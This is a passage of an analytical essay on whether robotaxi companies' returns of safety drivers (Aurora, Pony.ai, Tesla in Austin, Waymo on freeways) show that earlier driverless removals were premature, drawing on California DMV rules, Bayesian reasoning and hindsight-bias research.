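# Do reversals show that earlier safety-driver removals were premature?

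## What counts as a removal, a reversal and a premature decision

In a self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, a computer does all the driving on certain roads, which includes watching the traffic, steering, braking and deciding when to change lanes. Several companies have built such cars to serve as taxis. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, runs the best-known of these taxi services in the United States. Cruise, a subsidiary of the carmaker General Motors, competed with it until General Motors stopped funding the work in December 2024. Both companies first tested their cars with a trained person in the driver's seat who could take over. When they judged the system ready, they sent cars out with that seat empty.

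After a company removes its safety drivers, they sometimes return, or the cars stop running. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and in 2026 Waymo ended driverless trips on freeways but kept testing there with staff at the wheel. Many people take such a step as proof that the company removed its safety drivers too soon. Judging that claim requires knowing what the company decided at the time, what it later undid, and what "too soon" means. People often talk past each other on the last point because the phrase has at least four meanings.

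### The safety driver and the staff who remain

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a test car, watches the road and the automated system, and steers or brakes when the system fails. Waymo calls this person an "autonomous specialist". California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the testing rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in 2026, uses the term "autonomous vehicle test driver" for a person in the driver's seat who can take control at any moment. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules, requires this person to monitor the surrounding traffic, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the system interprets the scene and acts on it. Candidates need three years with a valid license and at most one violation point, no conviction for drunk or drugged driving in the past ten years, and company training that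 includes recovery from hazardous situations.

Safety drivers protect people, and their takeovers also give the company evidence of what its system may have handled badly. Until the new rules, companies in California had to report every "disengagement", meaning every time the automated mode went off, even when a cautious driver took over as a matter of routine. The California DMV dropped this requirement because it found that the figures gave little insight into safety. Companies now report only takeovers prompted by a malfunction serious enough to keep the system from doing its share of the driving, and they must report these regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened without the driver. All such evidence is limited because, once the driver has braked, nobody can see what the car would have done. A record of supervised miles therefore describes the car and driver together,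 and a company that wants to remove the driver has to infer from it how the car would do alone.

People stay involved after the safety driver is removed. The California DMV distinguishes between remote assistants and remote drivers. When the car can't handle a situation, an assistant sends it information, advice or a new goal, or tells it to come to a safe stop. A remote driver steers and brakes from a distance in real time. An assistant must be able to immobilize the car and to stop it in its path. Companies must staff a telephone line that answers emergency services within 30 seconds, and must order their fleets out of an area within two minutes of an official's message. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that remote workers may step in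 when its robotaxis meet something unusual, and that some of these workers are in the Philippines.

The remote assistant is a weaker safeguard than the person in the seat. A safety driver watches one car the whole time, while an assistant mostly waits for a car to request help over a network with some delay. A car that fails to recognize a hazard will not request help. Help can also be slow. When police activity in Las Vegas trapped some robotaxis of Zoox, another developer, the company needed about ten minutes to free them even with remote assistants at work, its senior director of safety strategy and operations said in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*.

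### What a company decides when it empties the seat

A removal is the decision to run cars on public roads with no safety driver on board, for a stated place, road type and software version. California's permit application shows fairly well what else the decision includes, because companies there have to put it in writing.

Applications to the DMV start with the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the company has approved the system to drive. The applicant must also name the conditions in which the system cannot drive reliably and explain how the car leaves automated mode when it encounters them. The applicant also gives the DMV the version of the driving software in each car.

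As evidence, a company then reports its supervised mileage, its collisions over the past year, certain braking events, and the malfunctions that forced a driver to take over. It also describes its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The argument has to cover, among other things, how the company tests for known and unknown dangers, how remote assistance works and with what delays, and how the company investigates incidents. The California DMV asks for a description of the evidence but does not require all of it, since the full file may be very large and technical. Outsiders who later want to know what a company knew when it removed its safety drivers therefore cannot assume that the regulator has the full file.

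The "no unreasonable risk" standard sets no numerical threshold. The department acknowledges that the field has no single safety standard and asks each manufacturer to state which standards and methods it applied. Each company therefore chooses its own acceptance criterion for deciding when its system is ready. It might require a lower estimated rate of serious crashes than human drivers have on the same streets, a pass in every one of several thousand simulated scenes, or only that no known serious fault remains.

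Finally, someone is accountable for the decision to remove the safety driver. In California, the person who signs the list of test vehicles must have authority to bind the company and signs under penalty of perjury. Before any test on public roads, the manufacturer must have reasonably determined that its cars can operate safely in each domain. Before it opens a commercial service, it must certify that its own tests have satisfied it that the cars are safe. The DMV then reviews the application and may call in outside experts. A removal in California has the approval of both the company and the state, but the company decides first and with more information.

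### California's three stages

Most of the dispute over these decisions has taken place in California, where companies advance in three steps, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A company tests with safety drivers, then without them, and then leaves the testing program for what the rules call deployment. During testing it may carry members of the public but may not charge them. The basic mileage requirement is 50,000 miles per phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's announcement of the 2026 rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the requirements for driverless deployment.

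| Step | Driver's seat | Miles a light vehicle needs first | Miles a heavy truck needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised testing | Safety driver | None on public roads, but tests under controlled conditions | The same |
| Driverless testing | Empty | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Driverless deployment | Empty | A further 50,000 without one | A further 500,000 without one, at least 100,000 of them in California |
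| New area, road type or much higher speed under a driverless testing permit | Empty | 25,000 with a safety driver | 250,000 with a safety driver, at least 50,000 of them in California |

A light vehicle thus needs a total of 100,000 miles before it can operate commercially without a driver, and a heavy truck needs a million, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. These requirements came after all of Cruise's removals and Waymo's early ones.

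These minimums are also too small to show how often a car would kill someone. In 2015, US traffic crashes killed 1.12 people per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 50,000 miles of ordinary human driving would lead to about 0.0006 deaths, so a robotaxi could be far more lethal than a person and still finish its supervised miles without killing anyone. Those miles can show whether the car gets around the area without its driver having to intervene often. Companies may drive much more than the minimum. Waymo had logged 3.5 million test miles when it began running cars without backup drivers in the Phoenix area in 2017, according to MPR News' *Study backs getting driverless cars on the road*. At the human rate, even that distance would lead to only about 0.04 deaths. Waymo also limited who could ride, at first to its own employees.

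### What returns, what stops, and who decides

A reversal is a later decision that ends driverless operation in all or part of what a removal covered. Some reversals are reinstatements, in which the company puts safety drivers back and the service continues. The company can put them back in every car. It can also do so only on one type of road (as Waymo did with freeways), in one district or in certain weather, without changing the rest of its operations. In other reversals, the company suspends the service and keeps the cars in the depot.

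A software recall is not necessarily a reversal. In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, that its vehicles have a safety defect, and for software the remedy is often a download. If the cars keep running without safety drivers while they receive the update, no reversal has taken place, even though the company has admitted a defect in software it once judged ready. If the company keeps the cars off some roads until the fix arrives, it has reversed the removal on those roads. The number of recalls and the number of reversals can therefore differ for the same company.

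A company can reverse its own decision overnight without giving its full reasons, but a regulator needs grounds and must follow a procedure. The California DMV can shrink a driverless testing fleet, narrow its operating domain, cut its hours or require a test driver to be present under certain conditions. It can also suspend or revoke the permit, normally after 15 days' notice. It acts at once when it finds an "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The grounds go well beyond bad driving, and a company can lose its permit over a lapse in insurance or a late answer to a request for information. A business partner could also insist on a person in the seat, whether a ride-hailing firm that offers the cars on its app or the manufacturer of a truck on which another company has installed its driving system.

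A company reverses a removal when it puts safety drivers back on roads where it had run cars without them. Starting in a new city with safety drivers is not a reversal, because the earlier removal never covered that city. For example, a company with a driverless testing permit in San Francisco that wants to add Sacramento must first drive 25,000 supervised miles and apply for a change to the permit. The same applies if it wants to add a new type of road or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Testing new software in a few supervised cars is not a reversal either, if the driverless fleet in that city carries on as usual.

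### Four meanings of "premature"

A critic who calls a removal premature may mean that the cars were in fact too dangerous. Suppose that in the domain of the removal the cars cause serious harm at a true rate of r per mile, and that the highest acceptable rate is a. The removal was premature by risk if r was greater than a, regardless of what anybody knew. People dispute the choice of a. The national average of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles is a common starting point, but it includes drunk drivers, old cars and dark rural roads, so a taxi in a sunny suburb should probably have to meet a stricter standard. The true rate r can't be observed, only estimated from the miles driven so far.

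Another critic may mean that the company had too little evidence to be confident. A removal was premature on the evidence if the data then available did not make it likely enough that r was at or below a. This ex ante judgment rests on what the company knew, or could have known, when it decided, so a company that skipped an obvious test cannot defend itself by saying that it had no bad results.

A removal can be premature in one sense but not the other. If a company removes its safety drivers after 2,000 miles of testing, the removal is premature on the evidence even if its cars happen to be twice as safe as human drivers. A company that tested for years may still have missed a sensor fault that appears only in a rare kind of glare. If that fault is bad enough to raise r above a, removing the drivers was premature by risk, though perhaps nobody could have faulted the decision at the time.

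A removal can also be called premature by the company's own criteria, if the company removed the driver before meeting the conditions it had set in writing. Checking this doesn't require estimating a crash rate, but it does require internal documents, which outsiders seldom have. A company can still endanger people while meeting lax criteria, or have ample evidence of safety despite missing one item on a very strict list. But when a company misses its own criteria, that does suggest something other than safety, such as a deadline, may have influenced the timing.

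The last of the four meanings is premature in timing. The removal was premature in this sense if waiting would have had better expected results, counting everyone whom either date affects. Only this meaning takes the downsides of delay into account, and the best-known argument for moving early concerns timing in this sense.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made that argument in a 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*. As MPR News reported, they compared futures in which driverless cars go into general use when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers with futures in which society waits until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Over 30 years or more, the early start saved more lives, in some cases more than half a million, even though the first cars would still crash and kill people. This was because the early cars were already somewhat safer than people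 and improved faster in use than they would have in continued testing.

A rough calculation shows that early use could save more lives by speeding up improvement than through the safety of the early cars themselves. Over 100 billion miles a year, human drivers would cause about 1,120 deaths. Cars that are 10 percent safer would save 112 lives a year, and cars that are 90 percent safer would save 1,008. If early use brings the much safer cars forward by one year, it saves 896 additional lives that year, eight times what the slightly safer cars save in a year. The argument therefore depends mainly on the assumption that putting cars into service speeds their improvement. If it did so only a little, an early start would still save lives as long as the cars were slightly safer than people, but far fewer. If the cars were actually 10 percent worse than people, each year of use would cause 112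 additional deaths, and only faster improvement could make up for them.

The argument is somewhat weaker for a single removal than for national policy. A company that keeps its safety drivers still learns from every mile. By waiting, it gives up the experience it can only get by driving without them, and the savings that would let its fleet grow. These benefits may be large, since a driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble hides certain failures. But the loss from waiting is smaller than in RAND's comparison, which is between cars in use and cars held back.

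Kalra had also told a House committee earlier that year that nobody has a proven, practical way to test the safety of autonomous vehicles before widespread use, so a company may struggle to tell whether its cars have reached the 10 percent mark. She and Groves doubted whether the public would accept deaths from early cars, because people judge a risk partly by whether they chose it and can control it. A crash that turns a city against driverless cars could delay safer ones, and any calculation of timing has to include that risk. Consumer advocates reached the opposite policy conclusion from the same uncertainty. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety asked federal officials to keep highly autonomous vehicles off public roads until they had gone through far more simulation.

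### Sound decisions with bad outcomes

All four meanings concern the decision to remove the driver, but the public mostly sees what happened afterward. A removal was sound if the evidence at the time justified it. That is separate from whether it turned out well, so there are four possible combinations. The cases below are invented.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | A company removes its drivers in a dry suburb after 900,000 supervised miles, having met every criterion and passed an outside review. Two years go by without a serious injury. | The same company removes its drivers on the same evidence. In the third month a drunk driver runs a red light at 80 miles per hour and kills a robotaxi passenger. The company puts its drivers back while it investigates. |
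| Unsound decision | A rival removes its drivers the week before an investor meeting, although its engineers have not fixed a known fault in left turns across traffic. The streets are quiet, the fault never shows and nobody gets hurt. | The rival does the same in a busier town. In the third week a car turns left across the path of a motorcyclist and injures him badly. The state suspends the permit. |

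Both companies in the right-hand column had a reversal, but only one made a bad decision. The rival in the lower left deserves more criticism than the company in the upper right, even though it has had no reversal or crash. Someone who knew only the news reports would rank the three companies in the wrong order.

A crash should still raise suspicion that a removal was unsound, because unsound removals lead to crashes more often than sound ones. How much depends on the kind of crash. The collision with the drunk driver is almost no evidence about the robotaxi's software, while the left-turn crash strongly suggests the fault that the engineers had listed. A reversal can also happen without any bad outcome. If the lucky rival had reviewed its files in the second month, found the open fault and put its drivers back, it would have corrected an unsound decision before anyone was hurt, and critics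 would probably have counted the reversal against it.

### Robustness, and why streets and freeways differ

A removal is robust if it stays justified when the mileage, software, roads or assumptions change within the range the company meant it to cover. A company may have good grounds for removing safety drivers in the conditions it knows best but weak grounds near the limits of the same approval, so a removal can be justified for only some of the conditions it covers.

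Suppose a company asks to remove safety drivers on city streets and freeways at once. Its acceptance criterion is no more than one serious takeover per 250,000 supervised miles, and it passes with six in two million miles, or one per 333,000. But only 40,000 of those miles were on freeways, and they included two of the six takeovers. That is one per 20,000 miles, more than twelve times the limit, while the rate on city streets was one per 490,000. Even with no freeway takeovers, 40,000 miles would be too few to show that the freeway rate was as low as one per 250,000.

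A car at 65 miles per hour also carries about 4.7 times the kinetic energy it has at 30. The standard response when a robotaxi can't handle a situation is to stop, and the California DMV defines the "minimal risk condition", the state a failing car should reach, as stable and stopped. On a city street, a stopped robotaxi holds up traffic. In a freeway lane, it is an obstacle that other cars approach at full speed. A safety argument that relies on stopping when in doubt may therefore work on city streets but fail on freeways, even with the same software. A company that later takes its cars off freeways may have misjudged only the freeways, so the withdrawal alone is a poor reason to doubt its safety on city streets.

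The California DMV lists seven changes for which a company must seek a modified driverless testing permit, including new roads, new areas, new hours and a new vehicle model. A new version of the driving software is not on the list, although the company has to state the version when it applies. A year after a company removes its safety drivers, its cars may therefore run software that did not exist when the state approved them, and it is largely up to the company to judge whether the original evidence still applies.

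A removal that worked with a small fleet can also fail when the fleet grows, even on the same streets. As a precaution, Waymo trained its cars to call for remote guidance at a traffic light that is out of order. When a power outage knocked out the signals across part of San Francisco, so many cars called at once that they overwhelmed the staff, and many of them stopped and blocked traffic. Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, said at a NHTSA forum that the usual safeguard had worked against the company, Axios reported. She concluded that during such an outage the car should sometimes rely on its own reading of the junction and treat it as a four-way stop, without waiting for an answer. The original rule depended on the assumption that calls would arrive a few at a time, which nobody would have had reason to question with a small fleet on ordinary days.

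## Why drivers are put back, and what each reason says about the removal

People who treat a reversal as proof of a premature removal usually leave most of their argument unstated. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The company or a regulator reversed the removal.
2. It did so because the system was less safe than the company had believed.
3. The system was already that unsafe on the day of the removal.
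4. The people who decided on the removal could have known this.

If all four claims are true, and "less safe" means that serious harm occurred at more than the acceptable rate, the removal was premature both by risk and on the evidence. If the company could not have known, it was premature only by risk. If the system became unsafe only later, the removal may have been sound when the company made it. Whether the company could have known is the hardest claim to judge fairly, because hindsight bias makes past dangers look more foreseeable than they were. The claims about cause and timing are easier to check against cases and are fairly often false, and in one case it isn't clear that a reversal took place.

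### Aurora and the truck maker's request

Aurora Innovation develops an automated driving system for heavy trucks. On May 1, 2025, it announced that its trucks were hauling freight in Texas with nobody in the driver's seat. On some trips an observer rode in the back of the cab. On May 16 the company said it was moving the observer to the driver's seat.

In *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025), Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote that PACCAR, which built the trucks, had asked for a person in the driver's seat "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle ...". He wrote that Aurora was confident the trucks could operate safely without that person, citing a safety case covering nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, but had agreed out of respect for a long-time partner. *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025), in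 the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, reports that an Aurora spokesperson said neither safety concerns nor newly discovered technical problems prompted the move. For PACCAR's side, the spokesperson pointed to a statement by Paul Konasewich, who manages the PACCAR Innovation Center. The part the magazine quoted is about building autonomous trucks in large numbers and does not mention putting a person back in the driver's seat.

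The public explanation of PACCAR's motive therefore comes from Aurora. If it is accurate, the reversal is almost no evidence about how well Aurora's software drives. It could still count against the removal, because the truck has to be safe without a driver too. If a prototype brake or steering part could fail in a way that only a person at the wheel could handle, Aurora should not have sent the truck out with the seat empty, however good the software was. Or PACCAR may have worried only about its liability for parts it had not finished certifying. Urmson's post does not name the parts, so it doesn't show which was the case.

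The two accounts also differ on what the person in the seat could do. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed. The spokesperson told Heavy Duty Trucking that observers never intervene while the truck is in driverless mode and could sit anywhere. Their job was to help the truck recover after it had pulled onto the shoulder, for example because of rain, in which Aurora had not yet validated the system. On the spokesperson's account, the observer was not a safety driver and Aurora's change was hardly a reinstatement. But then it is unclear what PACCAR gained by asking for someone in the driver's seat.

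Aurora kept expanding afterward. The company headlines below Urmson's post, the latest from May 2026, include a new route to Oklahoma City with Volvo and a carrier choosing Aurora to scale its autonomous fleet to 500 trucks. It is unclear from them whether PACCAR's trucks now run with the driver's seat empty.

### Pony.ai and the center divider

Pony.ai, a Chinese developer backed by Toyota, had to put drivers back because of how one of its cars drove. The company received a California permit in May 2021 to test six cars without safety drivers in Fremont, Milpitas and Irvine, according to OECD's *Pony.ai Receives Permit to Test Fully Driverless Cars in California* (2021). On October 28, one of its cars turned right onto a boulevard in Fremont, began changing lanes to the left in autonomous mode, and hit the center divider and a traffic sign. Nobody was hurt and no other vehicle was involved.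 The California DMV suspended the driverless permit on November 19, effective immediately. Insurance Journal's *California Halts Pony.Ai’s Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021) reported that the DMV had never suspended such a permit before, and that it was unclear what about the crash had prompted the suspension.

A car that hits a divider with no other vehicle involved has probably made its own mistake. In this case the cause was a software fault, which Pony.ai had already found and repaired when it agreed in March 2022 to recall three cars over the crash, according to The Robot Report. The system was therefore less safe than the company had believed, at least in that maneuver. But one crash without injuries is weak evidence that the cars were too dangerous overall, and a regulator may suspend a permit as a precaution before reaching that conclusion. If the software already had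 the fault when driverless testing began, the system was that unsafe from the start, but removing the safety drivers could have been sound if an update introduced the fault over the summer.

The DMV's next action against Pony.ai concerned its safety drivers, not its software. In May 2022 the department revoked the company's permit to test with safety drivers, citing "numerous" violations by those drivers, TechNode (2022) reported. The department had concerns about the driving records of three of the company's 71 safety drivers, according to The Robot Report. The revocation is evidence about how carefully Pony.ai ran its testing program, not about how its cars drove. Simply counting lost permits would give the company two and treat a problem with its staff as a second failure of the system. The reasons for the 2023 permit action against Cruise were also mixed, and included what the company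 had told officials after the crash.

### What Tesla did in Austin

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin used to carry an employee, whom it calls a safety monitor, in the passenger or driver's seat. On January 22, 2026, chief executive Elon Musk announced that Tesla had begun drives with no monitor in the car. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that "a few" cars would run this way and that their share would grow, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). The rest of the fleet kept its monitors.

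Tesla kept watching these cars from close by after it removed their monitors. Hurd (2026) reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* that a rider's video soon showed another Tesla following one of them. The rider guessed that Tesla was using the second car for validation, according to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*. Neither Musk nor Tesla had publicly explained its purpose, according to SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised*. Staff in a following car can't reach the brake pedal, and nobody has confirmed whether they could stop the robotaxi remotely.

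What happened next is disputed. An ice storm that began on January 24 interrupted the service, and robotaxis sometimes stop for such reasons unrelated to their driving. David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast who had traveled to Austin to find an unmonitored car, took 42 rides and found a monitor on every one, in the driver's seat on the last five. Electrek's *Tesla’s ‘unsupervised’ Robotaxis vanish a week after pre-earnings announcement* (2026) concluded from this and similar reports that Tesla had scaled back or paused the unmonitored rides. The outlet is sharply critical of Tesla and called the launch a marketing stunt. On January 28, Musk told investors that customers were taking paid rides without a monitor, selected at random, and that Tesla had stopped using chase cars about a day earlier, according to a machine transcript in AllMind's *Q4 2025 Tesla Inc Earnings Call*. Fortune (2026) reported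 that it was unclear how many such rides had taken place.

Moss's experience and Musk's statement can both be accurate. If one ride in ten had no monitor, a rider taking 42 random rides would have about a 1 percent chance of always getting a monitor. That chance would be 12 percent if one ride in 20 had no monitor, and 43 percent if one in 50 did. Moss's rides therefore make a large unmonitored share very unlikely, but they are consistent with the few cars that Elluswamy had described. His rides weren't a random sample, though, since only a small number of cars were in service.

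Tesla may have put monitors back in some cars in late January, but the evidence doesn't establish this and Tesla did not confirm it. There is also no known link between their possible return and a driving fault. Electrek reported that a Tesla robotaxi hit a fixed object at 9 mph in January with the automated system engaged. But Tesla was then redacting the narrative section of every crash report it filed with the federal regulator, as Electrek complained, so outsiders could not connect any crash to a decision about monitors.

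The later record is clearer. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported that by July 22 Tesla was claiming more than 380,000 miles without monitors and "zero notable incidents". In August a crowdsourced tracker logged 170 Austin rides in 54 cars over two weeks, none with a monitor, according to The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. Ethan McKanna, who runs the tracker, had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. His count relies mainly on rides that app users log, but riders' posts on Reddit and X supported it. Tesla later published a safety report that gave its driverless miles in Austin between January 22 and October 18 as 2,118,015, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). That total leaves out miles driven with monitors, so we can't tell from it whether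 any cars went back to having one.

A monitor was aboard a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built two-seater, when the car drove into a water-filled pothole in August, according to a summary of federal filings in AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). The January removal of monitors had covered only the Model Y, so the monitor's presence was not a reversal if Tesla was introducing the Cybercab with monitors.

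### Dangers that arrive after the removal

Even when a company puts its drivers back because of how the cars drove, the system may have been safer when it removed them. The most obvious thing that changes is the software, since an update that fixes one maneuver can spoil another. Updates can also change how earlier evidence should be interpreted. In the driver-assistance software that Tesla sells to car owners, certain errors used to make the system hand control to the driver at once. Hurd reported that a recent version keeps trying to recover by itself. Drivers take over less often as a result, but takeover counts from before and after the change can't be compared directly.

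The best test is to replay the recorded scene of a crash through the software that was running when the company removed its drivers. If the old version makes the same mistake, the danger already existed at that point. If it avoids the crash, an update probably introduced the fault. Usually only the company has both the recording and the old software, so outsiders have to rely on its account or on an investigator with access to its files.

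Companies also extend the conditions in which their cars drive. Tesla has lengthened its hours in Austin to midnight, and TecnoAndroid reported that 113,000 of Tesla's first 3.1 million driverless miles, under 4 percent, were in rain. If the cars turn out to drive badly in heavy rain, the fault may have been there from the start, in a condition that the removal covered. If the trouble comes from a road type or an hour that the company added later, the removal may have been sound and the extension premature. Waymo halted freeway driving in November 2026 after its cars entered active construction zones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. Construction zones are hard to call a new condition, since any freeway will have roadwork sooner or later.

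Fleet growth can make serious crashes more frequent even if the crash rate per mile stays the same. Tesla had 42 vehicles on the Texas register in late May 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026), and 1,507 on November 17, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Registered cars are not necessarily carrying riders, but mileage grew too. Tesla's figures imply about 2,100 driverless miles a day until July 22 and about 31,000 a day from then until October 18. If the cars caused a serious crash once every two million miles, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be one about every two and a half years at the earlier pace and about every nine weeks at the later pace.

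In that example the cars are exactly as dangerous per mile as they were when the company removed the drivers, but people see them fail more often. If the company had expected one serious crash per two million miles and judged that rate acceptable, the crash would not show that the system was less safe than the company had believed. The company or a regulator might still put drivers back, because a crash every nine weeks is harder to defend in public than one every two or three years.

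Growth can also make each car less safe if the fleet outgrows the staff who support it, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power outage. The Next Web reported that Tesla does not disclose how many cars each remote worker covers, so outsiders can't tell how close its fleet is to outgrowing its staff. If a company expands without checking whether its support can keep up, the expansion is a mistake, but the earlier removal of drivers was not necessarily one.

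### How far a reversal should move a judge

A reversal is still evidence that the removal was premature, meaning here that the cars were too dangerous. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a reversal should count. The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a judge starts with a 30 percent chance that a removal was premature, and that reversals follow 60 percent of premature removals and 15 percent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 removals, 300 are then premature, and 180 of those end in a reversal. Of the 700 sound removals, 105 do. That makes 285 reversals, of which 180, or 63 percent, followed a premature removal. In symbols:

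P(premature | reversal) = (0.60 × 0.30) / (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70) ≈ 0.63

Of the other 715 removals, which were not reversed, 120 (17 percent) were premature. A reversal should therefore roughly double the judge's estimate of the chance that a removal was premature, and the absence of one should roughly halve it. Even so, more than a third of the companies that reversed had made a sound removal.

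The 63 percent figure applies when we know only that a reversal took place. Knowing the cause allows a better estimate. Suppose 10 percent of both premature and sound removals are reversed for reasons unrelated to driving. To keep the total reversal rates the same, we then assume that 50 percent of premature removals and 5 percent of sound ones are reversed because of driving.

| What the judge learns | How often after a premature removal | How often after a sound removal | Chance that the removal was premature |
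|---|---|---|---|
| A reversal, cause unknown | 60% | 15% | 63% |
| A reversal over driving | 50% | 5% | 81% |
| A reversal for an unrelated cause | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| No reversal | 40% | 85% | 17% |

A reversal for an unrelated cause leaves the judge's estimate at 30 percent because it is equally likely whether or not the removal was premature. If Aurora's account is right, its reversal belongs in that row. A judge who suspects that the account is incomplete might assign a 75 percent chance to an unrelated cause and a 25 percent chance to a real danger on the road, which gives an estimate of 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 81, or about 43 percent.

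The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who initially put the probability that a removal was premature at 10 percent, perhaps because an outside reviewer had examined the evidence for the removal, would raise it to only 31 percent after a reversal of unknown cause.

### Why companies may avoid reversing

These calculations assume that all companies reverse equally readily, but some reverse more readily than others. Suppose a cautious company puts its drivers back at the first sign of trouble, and so reverses 90 percent of its premature removals and 45 percent of its sound ones. A secretive company reverses only when a crash or a regulator forces it to, which happens after 20 percent of its premature removals and 2 percent of its sound ones. The judge again starts at 30 percent for both companies.

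If the cautious company reverses, the chance that its removal was premature rises to 46 percent. If the secretive company does not reverse, the chance falls only to 26 percent, because it would probably have kept its cars on the road even if the removal was premature. Applying the general figures would give 63 and 17 percent, which overstates the chance for the cautious company and understates it for the secretive one. The absence of a reversal would be much stronger evidence for the cautious company, lowering its chance to 7 percent.

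Critics who ignore this difference give companies a reason not to reverse a removal. A company that finds a fault can put its drivers back and explain why, or it can keep running the cars without them while its engineers write a fix. If the public treats returning drivers as an admission of failure, the second choice protects the company's reputation as long as nobody gets hurt. Investors may add to the pressure. Tesla's share price rose by more than 4 percent after the January announcement, SlashGear reported, and a public return of the monitors could well have lowered it.

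A company can also put monitors back without telling anyone. If only a few cars in a mixed fleet run without monitors, it can return monitors to those cars overnight, and riders can't tell whether that has happened or they were just matched with monitored cars by chance. Waymo is often described as never having put drivers back, although it reportedly did so in 2018.

Crash disclosures make faults easier to find even when a company never puts drivers back, which helps outsiders judge that company. By November 2026, the federal filings that AutoGuide summarized gave some details of the driverless Cybercab crashes in Austin, but Tesla still withheld the narratives for four crashes of Cybercabs with test drivers at the wheel.

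## Hindsight bias and judging decisions by their outcomes

People usually ask after a crash whether the company could have known how unsafe its system was. Knowing about the crash can distort two judgments. Hindsight bias makes people overestimate how foreseeable the crash was. Outcome bias makes them rate the decision to remove the safety driver lower because a crash followed, even when they agree on how likely a crash was.

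### What people think they would have foreseen

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first measured hindsight bias in the 1970s. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes how he gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and four possible endings. Some students read only the account. Others also read a sentence stating how the event had ended. The stated ending differed between groups and was usually false. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the account. For the war, each group had 20 students.

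| Ending | Average estimate by students who read no ending | Average estimate by students who read that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurka victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. Telling people how an event ended raised their estimate of that ending's probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The less likely an ending had seemed, the more its odds rose proportionally. Serious robotaxi crashes are much rarer than any ending he tested, so the effect on their estimated odds could be large, but his data don't cover events that rare.

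Students could not undo the effect when Fischhoff asked them to. He told 80 students how the events had ended and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing. Their estimates for the stated endings were still 9.2 points above those of students who did not know. Another 94 students had to guess how uninformed students had answered, and those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher on average than those who did not. This last task is closest to judging what a company's engineers could have foreseen.

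Hindsight bias is usually modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17, which varied with people's familiarity with the task. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 percent of those who don't, if the estimates follow a bell curve.

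Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. An online atlas of replications lists three attempts for Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975), two of which failed. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, who reported one of the failures in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), concluded that the experiment replicates poorly. Chen and colleagues replicated it with 890 people in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021). They also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977) with 608 people and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, close to the pooled figure. The bias is probably real, but Fischhoff's numbers don't reliably show how strongly it affects a particular review.

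### The same precaution before and after a flood

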